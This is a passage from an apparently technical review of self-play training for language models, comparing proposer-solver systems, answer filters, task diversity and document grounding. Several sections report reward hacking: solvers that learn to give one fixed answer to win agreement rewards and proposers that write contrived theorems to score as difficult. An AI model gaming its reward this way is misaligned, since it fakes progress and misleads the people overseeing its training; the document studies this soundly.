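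- **The proposer's reward.** The proposer always earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The pass rate depends either on Python's output or on the output that the proposer claimed.
- **The solver's reward.** An answer earns 1 for matching Python's output, or else earns the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with it.
- **The filter.** When it is on, a program must run successfully and give the same output twice. When it is off, any response that software can parse enters training.

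They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operators, whose programs always return a single whole number. This removed the effects of the model's earlier experience with Python and of outputs that vary between runs. The table gives accuracy after training. Before this training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language.

| Proposer's pass rate uses | Solver earns reward for | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
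|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three runs with the filter improved greatly, even when neither reward used the true output. All four runs without it ended below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model.

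The runs without a filter failed in two ways. A solver that earned reward for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its agreement score was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. When the solver had to match the true output, training failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how Python displays decimals, so there was no stable answer to learn.

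Results from the tiny language support this explanation. Its programs can't have unstable outputs, and the two unfiltered runs that rewarded true outputs stayed near the starting score. Only the runs that rewarded agreement fell well below it. But these results are weak evidence that the filter improves learning. The test had 150 questions, so the difference between 0.60 with a filter and 0.58 without one is only three questions.

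### How much can a filter let through?

Pu and colleagues next tested a leaky filter, which still accepted every good program but also accepted each bad one with a fixed probability, called the leak rate. In these runs, the proposer relied on its own claimed outputs, and the solver earned reward for agreement.

| Leak rate | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 |
| 0.05 | 0.668 |
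| 0.20 | 0.651 |
| 0.40 | 0.004 |

The share of bad tasks in training depends on how many proposals are bad as well as on the leak rate. If 30% of proposals were bad, for example, a leak rate of 0.40 would make about 15% of the admitted tasks bad. That share can grow during training if training on bad tasks makes the proposer write more of them.

The warning signs appeared well before accuracy fell. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Broader tests showed the problem later. At a leak rate of 0.40, the model could hardly predict outputs any more, but its average score over several kinds of coding task was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A self-play system can therefore maintain its score on a general benchmark after it has failed at the task it practices.

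In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at a rate of 0.05. Accuracy stayed close to the strict version's until step 400, then dropped to 0.420 by step 450, when the strict version was at 0.674. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that even a late, small leak is harmful. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same leak from the beginning barely reduced accuracy. Part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

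A model can stop improving even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, and progress stalled once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Letting bad programs through didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which a corpus could provide.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

In Python, without a filter and with the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it used the proposer's own claims. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and Pu and colleagues call it the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner, clearer programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily, so the solver sooner reaches the stage of giving one answer every time. With the filter on,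 the same pair of rewards worked well and reached 0.67.

The paradox concerns the speed of the collapse, since both runs ended near zero. The results from the tiny language don't clearly support it. There, the run with the truth-based proposer had the better final score, 0.38 compared with 0.18 for the other run.

"Grounded" in this experiment means checked by an executor. No run used documents, so applying the results to document-based systems is an inference, but there are two reasons to take it seriously. SPICE's filter, as Liu and colleagues describe it, requires only that a task have the right format, so it resembles the one that Pu and colleagues call "off". And if DARC's teacher ignored the document and answered from memory, the solver would again be rewarded for agreeing with itself.

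There is also evidence against comparing the seven runs directly with SPICE, which trained for 640 steps with only a format check while its solver kept improving. SPICE's solver has to match a key that the proposer took from a passage, and none of the seven runs tested that arrangement. A flawed question about a passage may also be partly answerable, while nobody can reliably predict a random output. A direct test would replace a known share of SPICE's keys with plausible misreadings, scattered at random in some runs and all of one kind in others. That would show how many wrong keys a document-based system can tolerate, and whether misreadings of one kind are as harmful as Wilson and colleagues' work implies.

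### Correct answers to useless questions

Even perfect checking of answers doesn't stop a proposer from exploiting its reward. The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, in which Bailey, Wen and colleagues present Self-Guided Self-Play, a system for proving theorems. They aimed to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems with a seven-billion-parameter model. The program Lean checks every proof, so a wrong proof can't earn a reward.

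For each theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver makes eight attempts at it. The proposer's reward is the product of two scores:

reward = difficulty × quality.

The difficulty score is 1 minus the share of successful attempts. It is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the quality score, a third role, the Guide, rates how relevant the new theorem is to the original and how clearly it is stated. The Guide is a frozen copy of the model with some extra training to produce scores in the right format.

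Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of their conclusions joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% in the original set, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove many of these theorems, so training had more usable tasks than before, but training on them helped the solver less in proving the original theorems. With the Guide, the invented theorems stayed similar to the originals in length and form.

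The Guide changed the final results less than it changed the questions. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gap is only a little above the 1.1 points below which they advise caution, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

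Tying each new theorem to an unsolved one mattered more. When the proposer had neither a target theorem nor a Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set. Freezing the proposer avoided the convoluted theorems but gave worse results than training it without the Guide, because the solver soon learned to prove everything the frozen proposer could write.

A document could partly replace the target theorem by giving the proposer a definite subject. It couldn't replace the Guide, because the proposer could still ask contrived questions about the document. SPICE relies on its prompt to prevent such questions. A Guide could do more to prevent them, but it needs a good standard to apply. Bailey and colleagues developed their standard by reading theorems from a long trial run, noting the flaws, and changing the Guide's instructions to penalize them.

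## Do documents keep the tasks varied?

Without a Guide, Bailey and colleagues' proposer kept writing the same kind of contrived theorem. A solver that keeps practicing one kind of task may learn little else, so self-play needs variety as well as correct answers. Liu and colleagues argue that SPICE gets variety from its corpus, because the range of documents "ensures continual novelty". Documents change what the proposer writes about, but tasks on different subjects can still be very similar.

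### Wording, topic and reasoning

Questions can differ in wording, in topic or in the reasoning they require. *R-Diverse* gives examples of questions that look more different than they are. Two of them ask, in slightly different words, how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. Another two ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by 3, 4 and 5 respectively in one question, and by 5, 7 and 11 in the other. The same method finds both answers, 3 and 20. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles differ in topic, but both reduce to the same pair of equations.

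Researchers measure each kind of variety differently:

| Variety of | Typical measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Self-BLEU, the average overlap in short word sequences between each question and the others | Rephrased copies |
| Topic | Distances between the questions' embeddings | New stories or topics that need the same method |
| Reasoning | Similarity between programs that solve the questions | Differences that the programs don't capture |

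An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can sort embeddings into clusters and count how many clusters the questions reach. They can also compute the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the n questions, divided by n. The score is 1 if all the questions are identical and n if no two have anything in common. A hundred questions made up of 50 copies each of two unrelated ones score 2.

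A model's answers can become more alike in meaning even when their wording stays varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared sets of 16 answers to the same prompt before and after post-training. The average Vendi score, which measured variety in meaning, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while a measure of variety in wording held steady or rose.

### Why a proposer without documents narrows

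An ungrounded proposer such as R-Zero's gets almost the same prompt every time, so its questions vary mainly because it samples words at random. Training then makes whatever earned an above-average reward more likely, and these small shifts compound. Suppose a proposer writes two kinds of question equally often, and each update raises the odds of the higher-reward kind by 10% (a rate chosen for illustration). After 25 updates, the number R-Zero's proposer goes through in five iterations, it writes the higher-reward kind about 11 times as often as the other.

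A reward for difficulty doesn't counter this because, as *CompassPlay* points out, tasks with the same pass rate can exercise the same skill or different ones. The model's existing habits also narrow the range of tasks. According to the position paper by Yu and colleagues, proposers favor familiar, cleanly structured tasks and neglect rarer but demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. R-Zero's repetition penalty is of limited help because it compares only the wording of questions in the same batch.

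In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured the narrowing by sorting the training problems from MATH into 128 clusters based on their embeddings, then assigning each generated question to the nearest cluster. He also tested his own system, Prism, which modifies R-Zero to reward the proposer more for questions in rarely visited clusters.

| Proposer | Clusters reached | Share of questions in the ten largest |
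|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's questions covered fewer topics than the untrained model's. One cluster held 951 questions, almost all about when one polynomial divides another.

The narrowing can happen early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero over five iterations and found that most of the change came between the first and second. The solver's average pass rate on the new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8B model, well above the 0.7 at which the filter rejects a question as too easy. Yet Self-BLEU stayed flat, as did the share of questions whose embeddings were far from all earlier ones. In R-Zero's own experiments, however, the questions got harder, so narrowing doesn't always make them easier.

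### R-Diverse and its two illusions

*R-Diverse* argues that R-Zero suffers from a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but train the solver on the same few patterns. One form is the local illusion, in which each batch is varied but old questions return in later iterations. The other is the surface illusion, in which questions in the same iteration have different wording or stories but require the same skill. When *R-Diverse* re-ran R-Zero, the repetition penalty fell from one iteration to the next, which would suggest more variety, but the questions became more similar both to earlier ones and to one another.

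To stop old questions from returning, R-Diverse stores the usable questions from past iterations in a memory bank. The proposer pays a penalty for resembling them:

P = ½ · max(0, s_max − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, s_mean − 0.25).

Here s_max is the new question's similarity to the closest stored question, and s_mean is its average similarity to all of them. The first part discourages near copies, and the second discourages questions that resemble the stored ones overall without copying any one of them. A question with an s_max of 0.9 and an s_mean of 0.35 loses 0.25, half the maximum reward for difficulty in this system. Old questions still make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

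To detect repeated skills, a separate model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it. Variables such as x and y replace words such as "chickens", and the numbers become inputs. The system then compares each program's embedding, rather than the question's wording, with others in the batch and the memory bank.

This method depends on the translation. Its instructions tell the translating model to guess the likely meaning of a flawed question, so a flawed question can count as equivalent to a sound one. One published example asks for ways to give each of 20 houses a "unique" color from a palette of ten, which is impossible if no two houses can share a color. *R-Diverse* treats it as a problem where only neighboring houses must have different colors. The paper also acknowledges that the method may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code.

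Both remedies seem to work. GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors and judged whether they were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's run and fell from 59% to 53% over R-Diverse's. The trends are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are high partly because GPT-4o had instructions to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to treat any two problems that use the same core technique as duplicates. As the memory bank grows, a close match becomes more likely by chance. This could explain some of R-Zero's rise, but it makes R-Diverse's fall more convincing.

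Removing parts of the system lowered the 4B model's mathematics average:

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 |
| No review of old questions | 51.18 |
| No comparison of programs | 50.50 |
| No penalty for resembling stored questions | 49.88 |
| No memory bank at all | 49.62 |

If these runs also lasted five iterations, even the weakest scored much higher than the re-run of R-Zero, which had fallen to 42.9 by then. In that case, either remedy alone would prevent most of the decline. This makes sense because a proposer that avoids repeating skills will also repeat fewer old questions.

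The questions still got harder. The untrained model answered 47.5% of R-Diverse's first set correctly and 39.0% of its fifth. But harder questions aren't necessarily more varied. The R-Zero number theory problems that *R-Diverse* traces over five iterations become much more complicated, but every one requires finding the smallest number with some property.

### Does more variety make a better solver?

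Mishra's results suggest that covering more topics helps only slightly. On 500 MATH problems, R-Zero scored 79.6, and adding the bonus for rare clusters raised the score to 80.5. Also restarting the proposer from the latest solver in each iteration raised it to 81.0, a gain of seven problems over R-Zero. Prism scored below R-Zero when the bonus was one fifth as large or 60% larger. Mishra measured coverage with the same clusters that Prism's reward uses, so the cluster counts favor Prism.

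Dineen and colleagues used a cruder method, vocabulary dropout, to increase variety. It blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary in each batch while the proposer writes, so the proposer can't settle on fixed phrases. Blocking 25% raised the Vendi score by about 15 kinds of question for both the 4B and 8B models. The 8B solver's average on six mathematics tests rose from 39.4 to 43.8, but the 4B solver's fell from 38.3 to 36.5. With only 15% blocked, the 4B solver averaged 39.3. They suggest that the smaller model can't work around so many missing tokens.

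Muddled questions can also make a set look more varied, so Dineen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions that GPT-4.1-mini judged well posed. The Vendi score was still higher with dropout, by 11.4 for the 4B model and 7.5 for the 8B.

In another test, they trained a fresh 4B model on the final questions from the 8B runs, keeping only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. It scored 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with R-Zero's. This is better evidence that the questions themselves improved, but variety may not be the only reason. The 8B proposer also wrote about twice as many usable questions with correct answers under dropout, so the fresh model may have had more to learn from.

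### Falling entropy, and what a document adds

A proposer also becomes more predictable as it trains. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* tracked this in Absolute Zero, using coding models with three and seven billion parameters. It measured entropy, the average of

−log P(next token | preceding text)

over the text that the model writes. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and close to zero when the model is nearly certain of each token. It fell during training at both sizes, although it stayed higher when the model was proposing than when it was solving. Freezing the proposer kept the 3B model's entropy higher, probably because the two roles normally update the same weights.

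R-Zero's proposer also had low entropy throughout the *R-Diverse* experiments, while R-Diverse's rose from 0.64 to 0.94.

Low entropy doesn't have to mean repetitive tasks if the prompt keeps changing. Information theory divides the variety of a proposer's questions into two parts:

H(Q) = H(Q | D) + I(Q; D).

The overall entropy of the questions, H(Q), is the sum of H(Q | D) and I(Q; D). H(Q | D) is the variety that remains when the document D is fixed, and I(Q; D) measures how much the question depends on the document. With no document and a fixed prompt, I(Q; D) is zero, so a proposer that becomes completely predictable always writes the same question. An equally predictable proposer that is given documents can still write a different question for every passage.

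Stored tasks can also vary the prompt. Absolute Zero includes a few in its proposer's prompt, and it did worse without them. A document helps only if the proposer uses it. Without SCOPE's checks, its proposer relied less and less on the article, which makes I(Q; D) small again.

### A new passage doesn't bring a new kind of question

SPICE picks its documents at random, so the topic changes even if the proposer's reward doesn't favor new topics. But the proposer still writes the questions, which can all be of one kind or can vary among causes, comparisons and calculations.

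*CasePlay* ran SPICE on medical case reports and found that an unguided proposer tends to ask about the most obvious clues, such as the final diagnosis, even though the reports also cover symptoms, treatments and outcomes. Over the whole run, SPICE's questions covered only about 33% of the source material, compared with 42% for CasePlay, which tells the proposer which point to ask about. SPICE's coverage levelled off early, so returning to a report mostly produced more questions about the same details.

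With 128 passages in each of 640 steps, SPICE's training draws from each of the 20,000 documents in its original corpus about four times on average (Liu and colleagues say two or three). Drawing from a document again adds little variety if the proposer bases its task on the same thing each time.

A prompt can control the kind of question separately. *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026), which is about training search systems rather than self-play, asks a model for several types of query about each document, including factual, causal, conditional and comparison queries. Giving the model examples instead made the queries more alike, because the model copied the examples' pattern. *Tool-R0* (2026) does something similar in self-play without documents, on tasks that require software tools. It randomly picks each task's subject, type of interaction, and number of tools and calls. This makes the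 tasks more varied, but a person chooses the options and how often each appears.

### Has anyone measured the difference?

There is little direct evidence that documents increase variety in self-play. Liu and colleagues support their claim with benchmark scores and sample questions. Mishra, *R-Diverse*, and Dineen and colleagues measure variety only in systems without documents, while *CasePlay* compares two systems that both use them.

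In *SPADE*, the model writes small interactive programs and then practices in them. The paper lists both a corpus and a memory of earlier programs among the components critical to the system's success. That suggests a corpus alone isn't enough to keep the tasks useful.

In the PasoDoble experiments, the model completed questions written from documents less accurately than questions written without them. Questions from documents are therefore less predictable, but perhaps only because they contain unfamiliar names and numbers, rather than because they require new kinds of reasoning.

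Outside self-play, *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) reports that instructions a model wrote from web documents had the most varied vocabulary of the synthetic datasets it compared and covered the largest area on a two-dimensional map of meanings. But such maps distort distances, and the datasets differed in other ways besides their use of documents.

Researchers could test the claim properly by having the same proposer write equal numbers of questions with and without passages, then counting the different topics and solution methods in each set. Passages might well add variety in topics but not in methods, because a passage supplies a topic without determining how the question is solved.

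### The corpus also sets a bias

Benchmark scores clearly show that the choice of documents affects what the solver learns. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPICE on mathematical documents, on general web text, and on an equal mix of the two. The table also includes their results for the untrained model and for R-Zero, which uses no documents.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
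|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| R-Zero | 45.0 | 29.9 |
| SPICE, general documents | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| SPICE, mathematical documents | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| SPICE, both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Each corpus helped most in its own area. Outside that area, SPICE did no better than R-Zero. It scored 29.8 in general reasoning when trained on mathematical documents, against R-Zero's 29.9, and 44.4 in mathematics when trained on general documents, against R-Zero's 45.0. A corpus therefore biases training towards its own subjects, much as R-Zero's instruction to write mathematics problems does.

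Some of this bias may come from the question format. SPICE chooses between multiple-choice and free-form questions according to the passage, so changing the corpus probably changed the mix of formats too. Training only on multiple-choice questions favored general reasoning, as the general documents did, and training only on free-form questions favored mathematics, as the mathematical documents did. Changing the documents while keeping the mix of formats fixed could separate the two effects.

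Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of document works best overall. They report an average of 44.9 over eleven benchmarks for the combination and 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. But the eleven individual scores for mathematical documents average 45.0, so the 43.2 appears to be a mistake and the two perform about equally. Seven of the eleven benchmarks are mathematical, which favors a mathematical corpus. If mathematics and general reasoning count equally, the combination scores higher, 42.8 to 41.6. It also exceeds the average of the two single-subject results by 1.7 points in mathematics and 1.6 in general reasoning, so mixing subjects may do slightly more than trade one skill for the other.

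## What does a corpus cost in open-endedness?

A corpus that steers training towards its own subjects may also limit how long the training stays useful. Self-play is appealing partly because it might keep producing worthwhile tasks indefinitely, a property researchers call open-endedness. Liu and colleagues say SPICE offers "open-ended improvement", although its proposer can use only questions that a finite collection of documents can answer.

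### New and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of items and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended if the series is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The two requirements are then:

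- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later item T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A series is novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later on. It is learnable if seeing more of it makes the rest easier to predict. Television static isn't novel, because once the observer has learned how the random dots are distributed, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

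In self-play, the items are tasks, and the observer that matters most is the solver. Tasks aren't novel if the proposer repeats itself, and they aren't learnable if their answers are random. Aiming for tasks that the solver passes half the time is a rough way to get both novelty and learnability, because it excludes tasks the solver has mastered and tasks it can't do at all. However, a task can have this pass rate without being a new kind of task.

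Because the definition covers an endless series, Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that trains on 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated 3D world and shows little new after about a month. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition and places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. For self-play, the practical question is whether drawing tasks from documents shortens or lengthens the horizon.

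### What documents rule out

The most basic restriction is that each question needs an answer key derived from the document. SPICE's prompt tells the proposer to leave the answer blank if it can't derive one. If a passage mentions an unresolved conjecture, the proposer can't ask whether the conjecture is true, because the passage contains no answer to use as the key. The solver can therefore practice on what people have already worked out and on what follows from it, but not on open problems.

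The questions that follow from a text can still vary widely, and can include one like SPICE's eclipse question about an alien moon, as long as the proposer can work out a correct answer.

The collection also limits the topics and time period that tasks can cover. A proposer working from documents gathered in 2024 can't generate questions about a discovery made in 2025. Because SPICE picks documents at random, a subject rare in the collection stays rare in training, even if the solver performs poorly on it.

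Raw text also favors questions with short answers that a program can check, though this is due more to the grading method than to the documents. SPICE limits verbal answers to three words and tells the proposer to avoid descriptions and explanations, so "Why did the bridge collapse?" would have to become something like "Which part of the bridge failed first?" SCOPE uses Wikipedia articles to write grading criteria for essays and plans, so documents can support longer answers if a judge grades them.

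### The practical costs

Someone has to collect and clean the text. SPICE took its 20,000 documents from two existing collections whose makers had already done this, but a specialized field may have no such collection. Once a collection is published, other groups can reuse it. Hugging Face's *spade-rl* page, for example, hosts the two collections of about 15,000 documents each that SPADE used.

Reading the text also takes computing time. SPICE's passages can be several pages long, while R-Zero's proposer starts from a short, fixed prompt. SPICE's proposer can make up to 1,024 attempts at each of 128 passages, so it could write up to 131,072 candidate tasks per step. The solver gives at most 8,192 answers per step, eight for each of up to eight valid questions per passage. A proposer that usually gets the format right would need far fewer attempts. Each experiment ran on eight Nvidia H200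 data-center chips.

Leaving out documents requires extra computation. R-Zero's solver generates 80,000 answers per iteration just to produce the answer keys and filter the questions. A document can supply a key without any solver answers, although a grounded system still needs some to measure difficulty.

### Is the alternative more open-ended?

A proposer without documents is also limited, because it can only recombine what the model has already learned. Liu and colleagues call a large corpus "near-inexhaustible" by comparison. That description fits the web, but SPICE used 20,000 documents and drew on each about four times. Its 640 steps were too few to show when a collection of that size would run out of useful questions.

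Hughes and colleagues discuss a similar case, a person who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles. The series seems open-ended until the reader's memory is full. After that, the reader forgets earlier material, such as the definition of a derivative, and finds later articles harder to follow. If the articles covered only a narrow subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would come to understand all of them, and novelty would end. By analogy, a small model might be unable to absorb all of a broad corpus, while a specialized corpus, such as CasePlay's 4,281 medical case reports, might run out of new material before the model reaches its limit.

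They also argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for an observer able to model that dataset. This counts against both kinds of self-play, since a model that invents its own tasks also got its weights from a fixed dataset. But they point out that people often make discoveries in narrow fields through experiment and reasoning, without a growing supply of text.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can't improve just by recycling its own output. OLMo-2 models went through several rounds of further pretraining on text they had generated, but neither their predictions nor their test scores improved, whatever the size of the model. The paper suggests that self-improvement depends on outside intelligence that people build into the training pipeline. However, these models were learning to imitate their own text, with some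 filtering but no reward for right answers. R-Zero's early gains show that a model can improve for a while when votes decide which of its own answers to reinforce.

### Does the loop keep yielding information?

Liu, Qi and colleagues make a more general argument, that self-play lasts only while each round of tasks contains more information that the solver can learn. The usual measures of information don't capture this, because a page of random digits contains a great deal of information but teaches nothing. They use a newer measure called epiplexity. Among all the models P that fit within set limits on size and computing time, it takes the one that minimizes

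|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where X is the data. The first term is the length of a description of the model, and the second measures what the model still fails to predict. For the best model, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable information. Both terms are small for a simple repeating pattern. For random digits, the first is small and the second is large. Good training tasks contain patterns that take a lot to describe but that the learner can still find.

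Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three conditions for lasting self-play:

- Writing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and improvements in the solver must carry over to the roles that write and check.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning, so that it can absorb what the tasks contain.
- The system must actively look for outside information that suits what the solver can currently do.

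The need for capacity follows partly from the definition, since a model of limited size can't hold an unlimited amount of learnable information. But requiring each round to contain more learnable information than the last seems too strong, because a steady supply of new things to learn would also keep the solver improving.

Their third condition implies that a fixed corpus isn't enough, because the system keeps training on the same material. They place SPICE in this category, saying that its approach "reduces to finetuning on the corpus". Yet earlier in the same section they cite SPICE as evidence that a model can keep writing new questions about unchanging documents, and that these questions can require richer reasoning. The experiments by Fan and colleagues are consistent with both views. DARC clearly beat next-token training on the same documents, while SPICE barely beat it in mathematics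 on the 4B model.

To search actively, a proposer would write queries based on the solver's failures and recurring errors, then write tasks that require the text it finds. If the solver kept mixing up two kinds of bridge, for example, the proposer would look for engineering texts that compare them. Live search already gives a proposer access to new pages, but it doesn't direct the proposer to the ones the solver needs. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that active search is difficult because the model has to recognize what it doesn't know.

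In their experiments, Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate the learnable information in coding tasks like Absolute Zero's, without using documents. They don't test the three conditions. Tasks that require a whole program contained much more learnable information than tasks that require an input or an output, and stronger proposers wrote tasks that contained more. The estimate rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, perhaps because larger solvers began to memorize the data. The researchers caution that few others have tested the measure, and that learnable information may not help with any particular task.

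J-Zero also improved for ten iterations with a fixed-size solver and no search for information. If growth and search are necessary, the effects of omitting them must take more than ten iterations to appear.

### Tasks that a program can grade

A code executor or a proof checker can grade answers that no document contains. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter can run a program that nobody has written before, and Lean can accept the first proof of an open problem.

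An open problem is a poor training task if every attempt at it fails, so Bailey and colleagues' proposer writes simpler, related theorems.

*Formal Disco* (2026) generates programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the initial collection. Over several rounds, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained on all the programs so far and wrote more, using a method that favored variety in four chosen features. Variety in those features increased overall, and some of the later programs were more complex than anything in Claude's collection. But the method selected for the same features that the paper measured, so the programs may not have become more varied in other ways.

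A proof checker also can't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system for mathematics could drift toward obscure theorems, much as Bailey and colleagues' proposer did without its Guide. Many worthwhile questions, such as why a bridge collapsed, are hard to state in a form that a program can check.

### SPADE: from a passage to a playable program

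SPADE combines documents with an executor. Its proposer reads a passage and writes a small interactive Python program, called an environment, rather than taking an answer from the passage. The environment sets a task, responds to each of the solver's moves and awards the score. *SPADE* illustrates the format with a word-guessing game. The program picks a hidden word, marks the letters of each guess and gives 1 point if the solver finds the word within six tries.

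The passage influences the task's subject but doesn't have to contain the answer, and the task can take many steps. But the passage no longer provides evidence for the answer. For example, an environment about planets could use the wrong formula for an orbit and still run and award points consistently.

The proposer also writes a hint that describes a useful strategy without giving the solution. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it for this comparison, and the difference is called regret:

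regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

If the solver wins 12 of 16 games with the hint and 8 of 16 without it, the regret is 0.25. If a fault in the program makes winning impossible, both averages are the same and the regret is zero. Regret can therefore separate hard tasks from impossible ones, which a pass rate of zero can't do. Regret, with negative values set to zero, makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint.

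The proposer varies high-regret examples from a memory of earlier environments. People choose six broad skills, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning, and the system works on three at a time. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. The comparison system, RLVE, trains on 400 human-designed environments.

| Model | Untrained | RLVE | SPADE |
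|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement is on tasks that resemble the training games. The 30B model's scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on the four sets of puzzles and 2.9 points on the other four tests. A second version of SPADE, in which the solver practices with simulated software tools, raised the same model's score on one tool-use test from 62.0 to 75.9.

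Removing parts of the system shows what the documents contribute. These are the best averages that each version of the 30B model reached at any point in training:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 from documents | 53.0 |
| Documents, but no memory and no proposer training | 40.5 |

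Without documents, the gain over the untrained model fell from 8.1 points to 3.3, and scores peaked at around step 111 of 400, then declined. The environments also became much more repetitive. By the Vendi score, every hundred environments generated with documents contained the equivalent of 68 distinct ones, compared with 4 for those generated without documents. At one stage, the version without documents produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

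This is the most direct measurement so far of how documents affect variety in self-play, and the difference is very large. However, the version without documents kept its memory, so the proposer was shown its earlier work and prompted for variations. This may have encouraged the repetition, and no published experiment removes both documents and memory. With documents but no memory or proposer training, the environments were just as varied, but the solver ended up well below its starting score.

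Cutting SPADE's list of skills from six to two did about as much damage as removing its documents. A person wrote that list, so SPADE's range depends on human choices as well as its corpus. *SPADE* also acknowledges that the proposer can't write environments more complex than its model can express, and that tests with fixed questions don't measure open-ended growth.

The hints worked less well on the smaller models. For long stretches of training, the 4B and 8B solvers did worse with a hint than without one, so regret contributed little to the proposer's reward. Both models still improved, perhaps because the difficulty part of the reward was enough.

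### Searching the space of programs

Cowsik and colleagues remove both the documents and the pretrained model. Their system starts with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a minimal language whose instructions can move along a memory tape, change values, repeat steps, and read or output bytes. In principle, the language can express any computation. The learner tries to predict each byte of a program's output from the bytes before it. Every string of instructions runs, and its output provides the correct answers for the learner's predictions.

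At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But a program can be hard to predict forever if it just adds random bytes, which is the television static again. They settled on a reward that looks for progress:

r = |⟨g, P ⊙ δ⟩|.

g is the gradient, the direction in which a program's output would push the learner's weights. δ is the change in those weights since the midpoint of training so far, and P rescales each weight's contribution as the training algorithm does. Output that the learner has mastered gives a gradient near zero, and random output gives one that is mostly unrelated to what the learner has been learning. The reward is high for output that the learner can still learn from and that builds on its recent progress.

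The learner then had to predict real text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA, without any training on them. Its error fell smoothly as the computing budget C grew, following

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where E is the level that the error approaches, A is a constant and α sets the speed of the approach. For web text, α was 0.123, compared with between 0.048 and 0.099 in earlier studies that trained on text directly. This doesn't mean that the learner predicts text better than those models do. It approaches its own limit E faster, but that limit is higher because the learner never sees any real text.

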